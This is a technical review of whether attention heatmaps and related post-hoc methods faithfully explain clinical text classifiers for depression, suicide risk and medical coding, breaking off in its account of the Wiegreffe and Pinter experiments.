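# Attention weights and post-hoc explanations of clinical text classifiers, and what clinicians need from them

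## Clinical text classifiers and what explaining one can mean

A clinical text classifier is a program that sorts writing by or about a patient into categories, such as "possible suicide risk" or "no sign of depression". To build one, developers collect many texts, label each with the answer they want, and let a learning algorithm adjust the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. The finished program, called the model, is usually too large for anyone to follow by eye, so developers often add an explanation of why a text received its result. In most cases, this explanation is a set of highlighted words. It is easier to judge if the reader knows how the model gets from the text to the result.

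### From a message to a flag

Suppose a patient types into a clinic's chat window, "Hi, me again. I feel hopeless and I can't sleep." The steps that follow are the usual ones.

The software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Hopeless" might stay whole or become "hope" and "less", depending on the model's vocabulary. An encoder then turns each token into a list of numbers, commonly several hundred. In most current encoders, the surrounding tokens affect that list, so "sleep" gets different numbers after "can't" than after "I love to". Because the numbers for "sleep" partly reflect "can't", and perhaps "hopeless" as well, it is harder to credit a result to single words.

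The model must then turn these lists, one per token, into a single list for the whole message. Some models average the lists, weighting each by its token's attention weight, a number between 0 and 1. Others put a special marker in front of the text and use the list the encoder produces for that marker. One of the depression classifiers in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) uses such a marker, with an encoder designed for long documents.

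Call the numbers in the combined list h₁, h₂ and so on. The last layer multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum s into a probability p:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Suppose the classifier gives the invented message a probability of 0.12.

Whether a score of 0.12 triggers an alert depends on a threshold, which people choose by weighing missed crises against false alarms. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that the telehealth company Cerebral ran on its patients' chat messages. The team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review by hand to avoid missing one real crisis, and after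 discussion the group settled on 20. If a missed crisis is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a message does less expected harm than ignoring it when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 0.048). This assumes the probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 5% of messages scored at 5% are real crises. The team used a lower threshold, 0.01. Either threshold would send the invented message to the crisis team, although the model gives it an 88% chance of being harmless.

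Cerebral's system had no encoder. It scored words and short phrases by how often they occurred and used those scores in place of h in the formula above, a method known as logistic regression. A filter passed along to the model only messages containing at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "feel terrible" and "negative thoughts". Every ten minutes a script posted the newly flagged messages to the crisis specialists, who marked each flag as appropriate or inappropriate.

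A heatmap, which displays the text with higher-scored words in a stronger colour, covers only the part of this process from text to probability. The filter and the threshold also affect which patient gets a call, but a heatmap cannot show them.

Even within that stretch, some parts are much harder to explain than others. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) describes a model as g(f(x)), where f turns the input x into features and g turns the features into a prediction. In Cerebral's case the features are phrases, so a clinician can look up the weight on "hurt" and make sense of it. With an encoder, g may be just as simple, but its weights apply to several hundred numbers that have no names, so most of the difficulty in explaining such a model comes from f.

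### Where the texts and labels come from

Few studies in this field use typed messages. *Natural Language Processing and Social Determinants of Health in Mental Health Research* (2025), a review of 1,768 studies, found that about 42% used clinical text and a third used social media. Only 14 used counselling data, and 8 used conversations with chatbots.

Clinical notes reflect a clinician's choices about what to record and how to word it. They are also hard to obtain. The 101 studies in *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (2026) drew on 42 medical institutions and a single public database, and 24 used records from one London trust, South London and Maudsley. Seventy of the 101 relied on hand-written rules, alone or combined with machine learning, so the encoder described above is far from universal in work on notes. Interview transcripts come from smaller collections.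 The best known, DAIC-WOZ, holds conversations between 189 people and "Ellie", an animated interviewer that a person in another room controls by choosing from 191 fixed prompts.

Clinical texts can be labelled in several ways, which differ a good deal in what they measure. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur et al., 2026) reviews 45 collections of text from outside social media. Some take their labels from a clinician's diagnosis under one of the standard manuals. Most researchers treat these labels as the best available, though appointments are short and clinicians are scarce. Other collections use a questionnaire that the patient fills in, and answers can be inaccurate because people misremember or want to appear well. The most common questionnaire for depression is the PHQ-9. Its nine questions, reproduced in *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), run from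 "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" to thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and researchers usually turn the total into a yes or no with a cut-off. The DAIC-WOZ collection uses a shorter version, the PHQ-8, which drops the question on self-harm, so its "depressed" label contains no direct information about suicidal thoughts.

When there is neither a diagnosis nor a questionnaire, annotators read the texts and assign the labels. Cerebral's three labellers, trained by crisis specialists, counted ambiguous messages such as "I need help" as crises. A model trained on their labels therefore learns a cautious policy along with a clinical concept. Annotators can also mark the passage that justifies a label, called an evidence span. A questionnaire total doesn't provide evidence spans because it applies to a whole interview rather than to particular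 sentences.

Social media labels are the loosest. Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues (2023), in *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior*, describe the standard method, in which software searches for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and counts the writer as a case. Even if the diagnosis is real, the writer is not in distress in every post, as Hassan (2026) points out in *The Divergence Hypothesis*. A model trained post by post on such labels will therefore be trained on cheerful remarks labelled as signs of illness. Hassan argues that these labels reward a model for picking up topic words, while human annotators respond more to how a person writes. Newer collections use a language model for the first sorting. For *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese collection, a language model picked out posts with explicit evidence such as a diagnosis or a prescription.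 People then audited the labels on 200 posts against that criterion, but nobody established whether the writers were ill.

Some labels are also wrong. In E-DAIC, the successor to DAIC-WOZ, Watawana and colleagues had to correct the yes-or-no labels of several participants whose labels contradicted their questionnaire scores.

An explanation cannot fix these problems. If the labels depend on whether people mention a diagnosis, the model will learn to detect people who mention diagnoses. A perfectly accurate explanation may reveal this, but it will not make the flag better evidence of depression.

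### Local and global, post-hoc and self-explanatory

The word "explainable" has no settled meaning in psychiatry. Joyce and colleagues surveyed 25 papers on explainable AI in mental health and found that the definitions were loose, and that many of the original studies gave the name of their technique in place of a definition. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, set out two distinctions that help to sort the techniques.

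Explanations differ in scope and origin. A local explanation accounts for the result on a single text, while a global explanation accounts for how the model behaves in general. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on the model after training. A self-explanatory model, such as a small decision tree, needs no such procedure because a person can read its calculation as the explanation.

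Both self-explanatory models and post-hoc methods can give local or global explanations. The path that one patient's text takes through a decision tree is a local explanation from a self-explanatory model, and the whole tree is a global one. For an encoder, a post-hoc method might explain a single prediction locally by giving each word in the message an attribution score, a number meant to express how far that word pushed the prediction up or down. Averaging the scores for "hopeless" over ten thousand messages gives something closer to a global explanation.

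Whether a model is self-explanatory also depends on its size. *Illuminating the Black Box* (Sheu, 2020), a primer for psychiatric researchers, notes that a linear model with a few terms is easy to interpret, but one with thousands of terms and many interactions may not be, even though each weight keeps the same mathematical meaning.

Attention weights are part of the model's own calculation, so some researchers call models that use them inherently interpretable. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless class the analysis of attention as post-hoc, because a person extracts the weights and interprets them afterwards. The label matters less than it seems to, since inherent interpretability is a claim that needs checking like any other, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

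### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, a distinction most later work relies on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each case. A printout of every number inside the model would be completely faithful but would convince no one. A list of the reasons the reader would have given would be as plausible as possible, even though it isn't based on the model at all.

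Heatmaps can fail in the same two ways. The invented message, "Hi, me again. I feel hopeless and I can't sleep", has a probability of 0.12, and the threshold is 0.048. The patients in crisis in the training data might often have written several times in one day, and the model might have come to depend heavily on the words "me again". Removing those two words would then lower the probability to 0.02, below the threshold, whereas removing "hopeless" and "can't sleep" instead would lower it only to 0.11.

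If a classifier relies on the phrase "me again" to label a message, a heatmap that colours "hopeless" and "can't sleep" is unfaithful, though any clinician would find it plausible because those are the words she would have picked. A heatmap that colours only "me again" is faithful, even though it looks broken.

The second situation has occurred in practice. Watawana and colleagues trained depression classifiers on only the interviewer's side of recorded interviews. The classifiers could often tell depressed participants from the others, relying on stock questions such as "Do you still go to therapy now?". A faithful heatmap for one of these models would highlight words spoken by the interviewer, not the patient.

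Inspecting a heatmap can't show whether it is faithful to the model. Lyu and colleagues note that an odd-looking heatmap may mean that the model works in an odd way or that the explanation is wrong about a sensible model. A reassuring heatmap is just as ambiguous. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility, and that checking faithfulness requires tests on the model itself, of which the deletions above are a crude example. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it is more useful to ask how faithful it is, for which model and on what kind of text. A heatmap leaves out a good deal by design because it scores each word separately, whereas the meaning of "can't sleep" depends on both words together.

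### Four uses for an explanation

The faithfulness and plausibility an explanation needs depend on who wants it. A developer wants to find faults in the model. A clinician must decide whether to act on a single flagged message. A patient may want to contest a result, such as a risk flag in a medical record. An auditor, working for a regulator or the hospital, has to review the whole system.

The "me again" heatmap is most useful to the developer, because it shows that the model relies on a shortcut and she can change the training data and retrain it. The same heatmap may do harm if it is shown to a clinician, who could reasonably dismiss a flag based on two meaningless words even though the patient has just written that she feels hopeless. The clinician needs appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

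An explanation can help users make better decisions even if it isn't faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmap highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the heatmaps that look better, and so make better decisions. But a developer who assumed the heatmaps were faithful would be misled into looking for a fault in how the model handles punctuation.

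Sheu observes that both clinicians and patients would want to know why a model classed someone as at risk of suicide. They may not want the same answer. To contest a flag, a patient needs something she can dispute, such as whether the words were hers or a clinician's paraphrase, or what would have had to be different for her not to be flagged. If her message scored 0.06, she was flagged because the clinic had decided that one missed crisis is worse than 20 false alarms. She would then need to dispute that decision, which even a faithful heatmap of her words would not show.

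For an auditor, the difficulty is often with the texts that have no explanation. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024) designed the models in *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media* to explain only positive results because, they argue, explanations of negative ones matter less clinically and would mostly repeat that the post contains no evidence of a symptom. That is sensible for a clinician reviewing flagged texts, but an auditor looking for missed patients has to start with the negatives. In a system like Cerebral's, the phrase list filters out some of those before the classifier scores them, so they have no probability to explain. An auditor also cannot accept an explanation as evidence just because it is convincing. Lyu and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation can hide a model's dependence on race or gender.

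## How attention weights are computed and what they leave out

A heatmap of attention weights shows only how much weight each token gets in the average that represents the whole message. How faithfully it explains the model's output therefore depends on what the averaged vectors contain and how the model uses the average.

### From hidden states to a probability

For the three-token message "I feel hopeless", the encoder turns each token i into a list of numbers zᵢ, called its hidden state. Many classifiers then use additive attention, which *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) describes as follows.

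The model first gives each hidden state a score. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned table of numbers W, squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1 with the function tanh, multiplies these by a learned list q, entry by entry, and adds up the products:

uᵢ = q · tanh(W zᵢ)

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + e^(u₃))

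If the scores are 0, 0 and 2.08, the exponentials are 1, 1 and 8, and the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The model uses these to average the hidden states:

c = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃

The last layer, or output layer, turns the numbers in c into a probability using the formula given earlier, where they appear as h₁, h₂ and so on. The sum s in that formula, here w · c + b, is called the logit.

Training adjusts W, q, w and b together, usually along with the encoder, until the outputs match the labels. The labels don't show which words should get weight, so training can settle on any attention weights that produce the right labels. Some medical coding models add a second training target that pulls the attention weights towards evidence spans, as *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) describes. This makes the heatmap more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

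### One set of weights for each diagnosis

Hospitals attach codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to each stay, mostly for billing and statistics. In MIMIC-III, an open collection of intensive-care records, a discharge summary has about 1,500 tokens and 16 codes, out of nearly 9,000 that occur in the collection. A model that used a single average of the hidden states would have to predict all of those codes from the same vector.

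*Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) replaces q with a separate learned list of numbers for each code, a method called label-wise attention. For each code, the model multiplies every hidden state by that code's list to get a score, applies softmax to the scores, and computes a separate average and probability. A summary that mentions both insulin and low mood then has one heatmap for diabetes and another for depression, and the sentence about insulin can be dark in the diabetes heatmap but blank in the depression one.

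The design has lasted through several changes of encoder. *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text* (2020) transforms the hidden states before scoring them, and *Does the Magic of BERT Apply to Medical Code Assignment?* (2021) puts label-wise attention on top of BERT, a widely used encoder. The encoder affects how readers should interpret the highlights. In the model by Mullenbach and colleagues, a high weight points to a ten-word stretch of the note because each hidden state summarises a window of that length, whereas a hidden state from BERT can draw on all the text in its input.

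### One heatmap, two encoders

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so its result can be split exactly among the tokens. Let rᵢ = w · zᵢ be the contribution of token i, the logit the model would produce if that token had all the weight. Leaving out the constant b,

s = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + α₃r₃

Suppose two classifiers both give "I feel hopeless" the weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. In the first, the encoder has spread the meaning of the message across all three hidden states, so their contributions are nearly equal. In the second, the encoder keeps the words' meanings separate, and only "hopeless" contributes. The table shows what happens to each classifier's probability if someone moves most of the weight to "I".

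| Encoder | Contributions of "I", "feel", "hopeless" | Probability with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | Probability with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads context | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Keeps words apart | 0, 0, 4.0 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

With the context-spreading encoder, changing the attention weights has little effect on the prediction. The logit is a weighted average of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, so it lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and the probability lies between 0.87 and 0.89. With the other encoder, the weight on "hopeless" accounts for most of the result. A clinician would see the same heatmap in both cases, with "hopeless" in the strongest colour, and could not tell from it whether the weight on that word had much effect on the prediction.

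Real encoders fall between these extremes. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how closely the hidden states of an LSTM point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means they all do. An LSTM is an encoder that reads a text word by word and carries a running memory. On MIMIC notes, the average was 0.46 for a task about anaemia and 0.61 for one about diabetes, compared with 0.02 for lists of numbers pointing in random directions. These figures are only a rough guide to the contributions, because two hidden states can differ greatly in ways the output layer ignores.

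Mohankumar and colleagues reduced this similarity without much loss of accuracy. When they penalised it during training, it fell below 0.1 on both tasks, while accuracy went from 88.5% to 90.1% for anaemia and from 92.3% to 92.0% for diabetes. A developer who intends to show attention heatmaps therefore has some control over whether the weights matter.

A running model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, so the weights cannot change on their own. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) popularized an experiment that overwrites the weights, and researchers disagree about what the experiment proves.

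### Sign, size and mixing

Softmax never produces a negative number, so an attention weight cannot show whether a word raises or lowers the predicted probability. Suppose a message reads "I felt hopeless but now feel supported", and nearly all the weight falls on two words. "Hopeless" has a weight of 0.4 and a contribution of 4, while "supported" has a weight of 0.6 and a contribution of −2. The logit is (0.4 × 4) + (0.6 × −2) = 0.4, which gives a crisis probability of 0.60. The heatmap colours "supported" most strongly, which suggests that it is the main reason for the flag, but the word lowers the probability. If "supported" were removed and "hopeless" took over its weight, the probability would rise to 0.98.

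*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this the problem of polarity and introduces a test for it. The test removes or masks the token with the largest weight and checks whether the model's confidence in its prediction falls. If confidence rises instead, the explanation has highlighted a word that counted against the prediction. This happened for 31% of Yelp reviews and 28% of news articles. The study included no clinical text, but clinical notes contain many phrases such as "denies suicidal thoughts", where a word's effect may well run against its usual meaning.

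Some of those failures may occur simply because the top-weighted word has almost no effect. Removing such a word will slightly raise the confidence about as often as it lowers it, and many of the increases will count as errors of sign in the test.

A word can have a large attention weight but little effect if the vector (list of numbers) representing it is short. BERT transforms each token's vector before weighting it, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted result, ‖α f(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the transformed vector. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 adds only 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 4 adds 0.4. On 992 Wikipedia passages, they found that rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas the weights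 had almost no relation to how common a word was. A heatmap of the weights therefore doesn't show that BERT reduces the contribution of common words through vector length.

Length has no sign either. In Liu and colleagues' tests on two models that answer questions about images, multiplying the weights by length gave a polarity error rate of about 40%, as high as with the weights alone. More generally, Yu and Ha (2026) argue in *Warranted Attention* that whether a weighted list helps a prediction depends on its direction, the other lists in the sum and the layers that follow.

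The surrounding tokens also affect the information each hidden state holds, so Chrysostomou and Aletras describe attention weights as referring to a word in context rather than to the word alone.

In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) describe a medical coding model that put a high label-wise attention weight on the word "and" when it assigned the code for postoperative wound infection. On a heatmap, this looks like an error. To find out what the hidden state contained, they trained a second network to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few components. Most components were tied to a recognisable topic. One, for instance, was active only for words related to depression. The hidden state for "and" contained a component for wounds failing to heal.

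They then checked other function words with high weights. For 91% of them, the code in question was among the ten codes most closely tied to one of the word's strongest components. This criterion is lenient, since a word can have several strong components and each adds ten possible matches. Even so, the result suggests that many of these odd highlights mark where the encoder has stored relevant information, not the words that information came from.

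### Many heads, many layers and a surplus of weight

The weights described so far come from a single attention step on top of an encoder. BERT and most other current encoders are transformers, which also use attention inside the encoder. In each layer, every token's new list of numbers is a weighted sum of the transformed lists of all the tokens. Each layer does this in parallel with several sets of weights, called heads. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a message of 100 tokens produces 12 × 12 × 100 × 100, or 1.44 million, attention weights. To make a heatmap, these have to be reduced to 100 numbers, one per token.

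Developers often average the heads of the last layer and show the weights from the special marker that represents the whole text. By that layer, each position already contains information from many others. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, plotted the weights in a six-layer transformer and found them almost uniform above the third layer, where every position may hold much the same information.

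Transformers also put a lot of weight on tokens with no content, such as full stops, commas and the marker that separates two passages. This is partly because softmax makes the weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why a token with a very short vector is a good place for the surplus weight. The length of a weighted sum can't exceed the sum of the weighted lengths, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing, and the token being updated keeps nearly its old values. Measurements by Kobayashi and colleagues fit this account. In BERT, the heads that gave the separator the most weight tended to have the shortest vectors for it (rank correlation −0.69).

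The token that receives the surplus attention varies by model. In transformers that read only from left to right, it is usually the first token, which every later position can draw on. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reports that such tokens also have small value vectors. In a translation model studied in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026), punctuation and the language tag received the surplus. Mohankumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in an LSTM, an older type of encoder: punctuation made up 11% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 29% of the attention.

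The translation study recommends filtering out such tokens before analysing the weights, which is risky in a clinical heatmap. Hiding a comma loses nothing if its high weight multiplies a list of very small numbers. But a comma can also have a high weight because its hidden state summarises the preceding clause, like the "and" in the wound infection case. Hiding it then makes the heatmap tidier but removes part of the basis for the prediction.

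### Attention rollout and attention-times-gradient

Attention rollout, proposed by Abnar and Zuidema, tries to trace the mixing back to the original words. Each transformer layer adds its result to a token's old list instead of replacing it, so the method treats every new list as half old and half newly gathered. With Aₗ as the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over heads, and I as the table in which each token keeps only its own list, rollout multiplies the adjusted tables of all L layers:

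rollout = ½(A_L + I) × … × ½(A₂ + I) × ½(A₁ + I)

If, after halving, 0.3 of the marker's list in the second layer comes from "sleep", and 0.25 of the list for "sleep" in the first layer comes from "can't", then the path from "can't" through "sleep" to the marker contributes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The multiplication adds up the contributions of all such paths.

Rollout worked well on a simple grammar task, predicting whether the next verb is singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the resulting ranking with the final layer's raw weights and with rollout. The average correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. They also compared both with a gradient-based measure on a sentiment classifier built from a smaller version of BERT, which is much closer to a clinical classifier. There the correlations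 were 0.09 for the raw weights and 0.13 for rollout, too low for either to agree usefully with the gradient measure.

Rollout corrects only for the mixing that passes through the attention weights. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that it does not distinguish positive from negative contributions and gives the same map for every class. A rollout heatmap for "depressed" is therefore identical to one for "not depressed". Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, add that the method leaves out the transformation of the lists and every part of a layer other than attention. In transformers that estimated people's age from blood chemistry, they also found that the scores depended less and less on where the tracing started as the tables for more layers were multiplied together. They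 use rollout to study how attention spreads information but reject it as a faithful attribution.

Attention-times-gradient multiplies each attention weight by its gradient to give a score that shows both the direction and the size of a token's effect. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if that weight alone rose slightly. In the three-token model, the logit is α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + α₃r₃, so the gradient for αᵢ is the contribution rᵢ, and the product αᵢrᵢ is the exact amount that token adds to the logit. For the message about feeling supported, the scores are 1.6 for "hopeless" and −1.2 for "supported", so they show that the two words push the output in opposite directions, which the plain heatmap did not. In Liu and colleagues' test, the product cut polarity errors from 31% to 2% on Yelp reviews and from 28% to 3% on news.

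Inside a transformer, the product of attention and its gradient is no longer exact, because more layers follow each weight and the gradient describes only small changes. Liu and colleagues found that polarity errors became more common as they added layers, for almost every method they tried. Variants of the product also discard different information. Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with a rollout-style multiplication, which gives a separate map for each class, but they set negative values to zero at each layer. *The Anatomy of Evidence* uses a method called AttInGrad for medical codes. It multiplies attention by the length of another gradient-based score, which discards that score's sign.

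Even an exact product divides the logit among hidden states, not words. With the context-spreading encoder, the shares for "I", "feel" and "hopeless" are 0.20, 0.19 and 1.68, so "hopeless" still gets the strongest colour, although the model could have put the weight on any of the words. Chrysostomou and Aletras showed how much this matters by removing words in order of score until the prediction flipped, on five collections that included MIMIC anaemia notes. With an encoder that handles each word separately, they had to remove 41% of the words on average when ranking by attention alone, but only 17% when ranking by attention times gradient. With BERT, the figures were 59% and 52%. When they gave the BERT models an additional learned score for each vocabulary word, the same in every context, the 52% fell to 29%.

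## The experiments for and against attention as an explanation

Before 2019, many papers presented attention heatmaps as explanations without checking whether the highlighted words had produced the output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace tested that assumption and rejected it. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed their reasoning later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Both papers used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III for two clinical tasks, deciding whether a patient had diabetes and telling chronic from acute anaemia. The summaries averaged about 1,900 tokens for diabetes and 2,200 for anaemia. Neither paper used text about mental health, so applying their findings to depression or suicide risk takes some inference.

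### Rank correlations with gradients

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank words in much the same order as other importance measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared the attention weights with two other measures. One deletes each word in turn and measures how much the output changes. The other is a gradient, here the rate at which the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The paper compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For example, "I feel hopeless" has three pairs of words. If two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, tau is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33. Unrelated rankings score about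 0.

With a recurrent encoder (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions), the correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.40 to 0.42 for diabetes and 0.46 to 0.47 for anaemia. Weights and gradients ranked 70% to 74% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Measuring each word's importance by deleting it, instead of by its gradient, gave nearly the same figures. With an encoder that processes each word separately before the weighted average, the correlations between weights and gradients rose to 0.75 for diabetes and 0.77 for anaemia.

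The higher correlations partly follow from the arithmetic. If each hidden state comes from a single word and the weights are fixed, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor for that word, so the two rankings are bound to be similar. In a recurrent encoder, each hidden state also depends on other words, so the lower correlations partly reflect how much the encoder has mixed the words together.

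It is harder to say how low a correlation must be before a heatmap becomes misleading. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the threshold is subjective and that gradients don't give the true explanation of a model either, although gradients and deletions agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Tau also counts every pair of words equally. In a summary of 1,858 tokens, only 45 of about 1.7 million pairs are between the ten darkest words, so a low score could come mostly from differences in how the methods rank words that no reader would notice.

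### Shuffled and adversarial weights

The better-known experiments changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's weights among its tokens 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In every dataset, they found texts where one word had a large weight but shuffling the weights changed the output little.

They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while keeping the predicted probability within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to about 0.69, for weights that fall on entirely different words. They often found very different weights, because a recurrent encoder spreads information across the hidden states. In one film review that the model scored as negative, the original heatmap highlighted "waste". The search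 moved the weight to words such as "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

Jain and Wallace concluded that one cannot say the model classified the review as negative because it gave weight to the word "waste", since other attention weights would have given the same result. According to this exclusivity argument, a heatmap is not a reliable explanation if a very different heatmap fits the prediction equally well.

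The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved it. Such weights were easy to find when the model predicted no diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words are near-certain signs of the disease, and that the predicted probability of diabetes drops if the weight moves away from them.

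They called this "the exception rather than the rule", but it matters for clinical flags because clinicians mostly see heatmaps for positive results. Whether it extends to depression probably depends on the text. The name of an antidepressant in a note may be decisive, like "insulin" in a diabetic patient's summary. In an interview where low mood shows in dozens of small remarks, there may be no decisive word, and many different heatmaps could fit the same score.

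### Repeating the tests on five clinical tasks

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the experiments on harder clinical problems. They used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 acute conditions a patient had. They also used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict complications after hip surgery and, separately, after knee surgery.

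The correlations between weights and gradients were mostly lower than before, ranging from 0.24 to 0.49 with a recurrent encoder and from 0.55 to 0.89 with the simple encoder. Changing the weights left the prediction the same in a large majority of cases. The diabetes exception may not carry over because these tasks lack decisive words. For example, a note written before discharge rarely contains a phrase that settles whether the patient will be readmitted within a month.

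They also replaced the recurrent model's attention weights with weights from a logistic regression trained on word counts. To get the weights for each note, they took the absolute value of each word's coefficient and applied softmax. The replacement reduced accuracy only slightly on most tasks. For one patient with a brain tumour, the weights changed noticeably, but the output only rose from 0.798 to 0.800.

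This result is harder to dismiss than the adversarial one, because the replacement weights came from a sensible model of the same task and nobody chose them to preserve the predictions. A clinician shown both heatmaps for the tumour patient could not have told from the output which one belonged to the model.

### Removing hidden states in order of weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) worked independently of Jain and Wallace and asked a narrower question. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the output layer. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so that the total was still 1. Their models sorted Yahoo questions and reviews of films, products and businesses into five or ten classes.

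Removing the hidden state with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which supports attention as an explanation. But the difference was often tiny. In models that weighted whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states one after another until the predicted class changed, ranking them either by attention weight or by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. This gradient is the contribution rᵢ in the three-token model of the previous section. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

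The encoder made a large difference. With recurrent encoders, the class often changed only after many hidden states with very small weights had been removed, so the few words shaded dark on a heatmap could not have been the whole basis for the decision. Encoders that mix only neighbouring words needed fewer removals. With no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

These results are less open to dispute than the adversarial ones because they compare rankings within a single model, without inventing new weights. They support the moderate conclusion that attention is a noisy guide to importance. A heatmap is more likely than random highlighting to identify the words that matter, but a better ranking is often available from the same model.

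### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with altered weights on two grounds.

First, a trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, so the weights depend on the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights separately for each text and never showed that a trained model would produce them. They had conceded that it might be unlikely to. The search's success is unsurprising, because an average film review has 179 tokens, which gives 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve.

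Second, an explanation need not be the only one possible. A model may be able to reach the same output in several ways, but it used one set of attention weights, and the reader can still learn something about the model from a description of that set.

On a conference poster, Wiegreffe and Pinter listed three things they would expect if attention were a faithful explanation. The attention weights should be necessary for the model to perform well. Trained models that make similar predictions should not differ widely in their weights. The weights should also be useful to a model that processes each word without context. They ran four tests.

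Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained each model with the same attention weight fixed on every token. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the model flags, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. They kept the clinical tasks and dropped the news tasks, because attention cannot explain much in a model that performs about as well without it.

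Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight times, each time with a different random seed. On the diabetes task, the attention weights for negative cases varied considerably between runs. This makes the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for those cases less remarkable. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to show a heatmap for a negative result, since ordinary retraining could produce a different one.

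**A trained adversary.** They trained a second model to copy the original's predictions while moving its weights away from the original's. Training minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in weights)

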